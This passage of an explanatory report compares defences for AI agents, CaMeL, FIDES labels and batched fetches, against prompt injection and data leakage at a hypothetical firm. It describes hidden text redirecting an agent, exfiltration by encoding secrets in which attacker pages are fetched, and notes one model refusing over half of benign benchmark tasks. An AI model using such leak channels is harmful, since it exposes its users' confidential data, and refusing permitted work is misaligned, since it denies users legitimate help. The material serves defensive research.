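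The pattern protects less when the plan leaves part of a call to be filled in later. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan fixes both the calls and the boss's address, but hidden text in a calendar entry can still change the body of the email. A search query has the same weakness if an earlier result supplies part of it.

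Fixing the list of queries also does little to prevent accidental leakage. If the assistant has already read the contract when it writes the list, it may include details from the contract. Halden would need to have the assistant write the list during the public stage, or have the buyer check it.

The drawback is that the assistant cannot follow up on what it finds. If it learns from a page that a promising foundry has merged with another, it cannot search for the merged company. It can write extra queries in advance to cover likely findings, but each one sends more information to the search company.

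### One email under CaMeL

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before data leaves. Debenedetti and colleagues combined it with a fixed plan in CaMeL, an agent design published in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may read it.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to send one of the new foundries the quantity and delivery date from the valve housing's specification. She types the foundry's address herself.

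1. A privileged model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files. It writes a short program that opens the specification, extracts the two details and emails them to the address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It opens the specification and labels the text with its source and its permitted readers, who include the foundry.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the quantity and the date. The software stores them with their labels, and the privileged model never sees them.
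4. Before sending the email, the software checks whether the foundry may read everything in it. The foundry may, so the email goes out.

If the program had also used Corrigan's contract, the software would have refused to send the email, because the foundry is not allowed to read the contract. Hidden text in the specification could make the quarantined model write a wrong date, but that model cannot open the contract or send anything. An attacker could alter the recipient's address if a program takes it from a document. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's check would still block a transfer the labels do not allow.

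Fixing the program in advance lowers the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 97 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel work. They divided each task among several agents, each running CaMeL, and included no attacks. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6 percent of the tasks without CaMeL and 73.2 percent with it. The completion rate of GPT-4.1, an older model, fell from 78.4 to 38.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half the tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test, but on the other 45 its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent. With so few tasks, most of these figures are uncertain by 7 to 11 points either way.

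The researchers switched off the checks on who may read what, so these losses come from the fixed program alone. A strict confidentiality rule would block even more calls. Most failures occurred because the program had to fix its steps before seeing any data. In a separate set of industrial tasks, some programs kept using the wrong data after another agent returned results for a different date range or machine. At Halden, a program that requested this year's prices could send out last year's without detecting the error.

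Labels can also get lost when one agent instructs another. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of tests without CaMeL and 0.5 percent with it. In every attack that still succeeded under CaMeL, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to the next, which obeyed it. Halden would run the same risk if it split its research between two assistants and pasted the first one's findings into the second one's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped the remaining attacks by passing such text separately, so that the second agent's planning model cannot read it. GPT-5.5's task success rate then fell further, to 66.0 percent.

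### The same email under FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data and shows the model only a placeholder name. The model can put the placeholder into an email without reading the data.

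For the buyer's request, FIDES would hide the specification, have a quarantined model extract the quantity and the date, and put the hidden result into the email. The software can then apply two rules before sending:

- The decision to send the email must come from a conversation that contains no untrusted text.
- Everyone who will receive the email must be permitted to read its contents.

When text draws on two documents, only people who may read both documents may read the text. If the buyer and the purchasing director may read the contract, and the buyer, the engineers and the foundry may read the specification, then only the buyer may read a summary of both.

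FIDES handles some tasks that depend on a document's contents. Suppose the assistant has to send a drawing only if the foundry's latest email asks for one. The assistant can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and a policy may let it act on that answer, because a single bit is very unlikely to hold an attacker's instruction. If the assistant needs more detail, it can open the hidden email, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions such as sending the drawing.

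The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when they were not under attack. In a data-dependent task, the agent must see a tool's results before it can choose its next steps.

| Kind of task | Share that is data-dependent | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
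| Office work | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding the data recovered some of the performance lost to the label checks, except in travel, where many tools remain available after the agent reads untrusted text. GPT-4o also handled the placeholders poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file blocked the payment tools.

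No attack in the benchmark succeeded with the label checks on. Without them, 21 succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the ordinary agent. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, and Halden will not know in advance where an attacker will write.

### Where labels need care

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires a tool that sends data out to satisfy only one of the two rules. If no untrusted text influenced the decision, the software assumes that the user intended the disclosure. This guards against attackers, but an assistant that had read only Halden's own contract could still accidentally send a clause to the search company word for word. Halden should therefore apply the rule on permitted readers to every outward call.

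FIDES also treats the user's request as public by default, so a search based on "find a replacement for Corrigan" would pass both rules. Halden has to label the buyer's requests confidential too.

With those settings, a search query drawn from the contract fails because the search company is not a permitted reader. Labels therefore do not allow the tasks that staging rules out. They are more selective than staging, though, because the assistant can still search for iron prices after the software has opened the contract, provided the contract stays hidden and the query does not draw on it. Costa and colleagues also suggest rules that consider how much information a field can hold, which might allow a currency code from a confidential quotation to reach the rate service. Their tests did not include this feature, and a small field can still hold a short secret.

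Neither design hides everything an observer might infer from the agent's behavior. A CaMeL program could open one public page if the contract has a notice clause and another if it does not, which gives the site's owner one bit of information about the contract. Costa and colleagues likewise exclude the order and timing of calls from their guarantee. They consider a stricter guarantee impractical because, once the agent has read private data, it would essentially forbid any call that outsiders can observe. An agent that can do its public research first could still work under that rule, which is the one-way switch.

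### How much a batch can carry

Even the public stage can leak the buyer's request, and some sessions have to mix private data with page fetches. In both cases, Halden can reduce how much the fetches leak by batching them. Its proxy holds the assistant's fetches, removes duplicates, shuffles the rest and sends them together.

Suppose an attacker's site has 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and the assistant makes exactly 20 fetches from it. The attacker sees only which pages the assistant requests and the order the requests arrive in. The table shows the number of different patterns the attacker could see.

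| What the owner can observe | Number of patterns | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| The order, with repeats allowed | 36^20 | 103.4 |
| The order, with no repeats | 36!/16! | 93.8 |
| How often each page was requested, but not the order | 55!/(35! × 20!) | 48.8 |
| Which pages were requested, with no repeats and no order | 36!/(16! × 20!) | 32.8 |

With repeats allowed, each of the 20 fetches has 36 options, which gives 20 × log2(36) = 103.4 bits. Without repeats, the options shrink from 36 for the first fetch to 17 for the last, so there are 36!/16! possible sequences, or 93.9 bits. Shuffling makes all 20! orders of the same pages look alike, which removes log2(20!) = 61.1 bits and leaves 32.8.

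Removing repeats alone saves less than 10 bits, and most of the reduction comes from hiding the order. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger proposes two ways to prevent repeats. The software can cache each response for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same full address twice in a session. With caching, the assistant can still reread a page, and the buyer misses only changes made to the page since it was cached. But an attacker could have the assistant wait until the cached copy expires, so Halden should keep its copies for the whole session.

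These measures protect long secrets better than short ones. Sending a 128-bit key would take four sessions, with one shuffled batch in each. To spell "Corrigan", the assistant would fetch seven different pages, because the second "r" is a repeat. The owner would receive the letters A, C, G, I, N, O and R in no particular order. If he had a list of Halden's suppliers, he could probably work out the name.

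The figure of 32.8 bits also depends on the attacker having only 36 pages. If he prepares a separate set of 36 for each position in the text, as in Radware's attack, 20 positions take 720 pages, and a shuffled batch without repeats carries the full 103.4 bits. A code that used any 20 of the 720 pages could carry 128.4 bits, just enough for a whole key. Halden would do better to limit the number of pages per site. With a limit of three, a choice from 720 pages on one site carries at most 25.9 bits, though an attacker may own several sites.

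The calculation assumes a fixed number of fetches. If the assistant can choose any number up to 20, the figure in the last row of the table rises to 35.7 bits. Smaller batches also leak more because the order of the batches remains visible. Five batches of four pages can carry 70.9 bits. If the assistant can decide when to send a batch, the timing carries information too, so the proxy should send batches at fixed times.

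### What a batch still reveals

Batching does not change the text of a call. If the buyer's three raw queries about valve housings, June and ending a contract arrive shuffled and together, the search company can still read all three, so the mosaic effect remains. Batching can even make it worse. Queries sent through an anonymising relay may be hard to link when they arrive hours apart, but three that arrive together probably come from one sender. Mixing them with other employees' queries would help, but the buyer's queries would have to wait until there were enough others.

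Labels deal with the mosaic effect more directly. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), identifies information-flow control as the only mechanism that covers both leakage from combined pieces and inference across sessions. If all three queries draw on the contract, the software refuses them all without having to judge how much each one reveals.

An assistant that must read one result before writing its next query cannot batch the two queries together. It can work in rounds, sending several queries, reading the results and then sending more. Each round gives a hostile page another chance to influence what the assistant sends, and whoever reads the queries can see the order of the rounds.

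### One list for the reviewer

Batching also makes human review easier. The buyer can read one list before the agent sends anything, instead of answering twenty dialogs for twenty pages. She would see the three queries about Corrigan side by side and might notice what they reveal together, which is hard when each appears in its own prompt.

Kolluri and colleagues give a similar example for incoming text. If an agent opens an email containing ten tasks without treating it as trusted, the user has to approve ten actions, but if she first endorses the email as trustworthy, she is asked only once. Because her endorsement covers everything the model reads in the email, she also has to see any hidden text.

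The researchers chose not to offer a similar one-time approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Halden's list should therefore show the exact text and destination of each call rather than a general request for permission to search. The proxy should then send only what is on the list.

Labels reduce the number of decisions further, because the software asks only about calls that break a rule. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential call completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and a version of FIDES that took the rules into account when planning completed 59.1 percent.

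The researchers did not test real reviewers and assumed that people would approve the calls in every successful run, so the figures measure interruptions rather than the quality of decisions. Long lists could cause approval fatigue, as repeated prompts do. A task that needs five rounds of searching also produces five lists, and the reviewer has to compare each new list with the earlier ones to see what the search company already knows.
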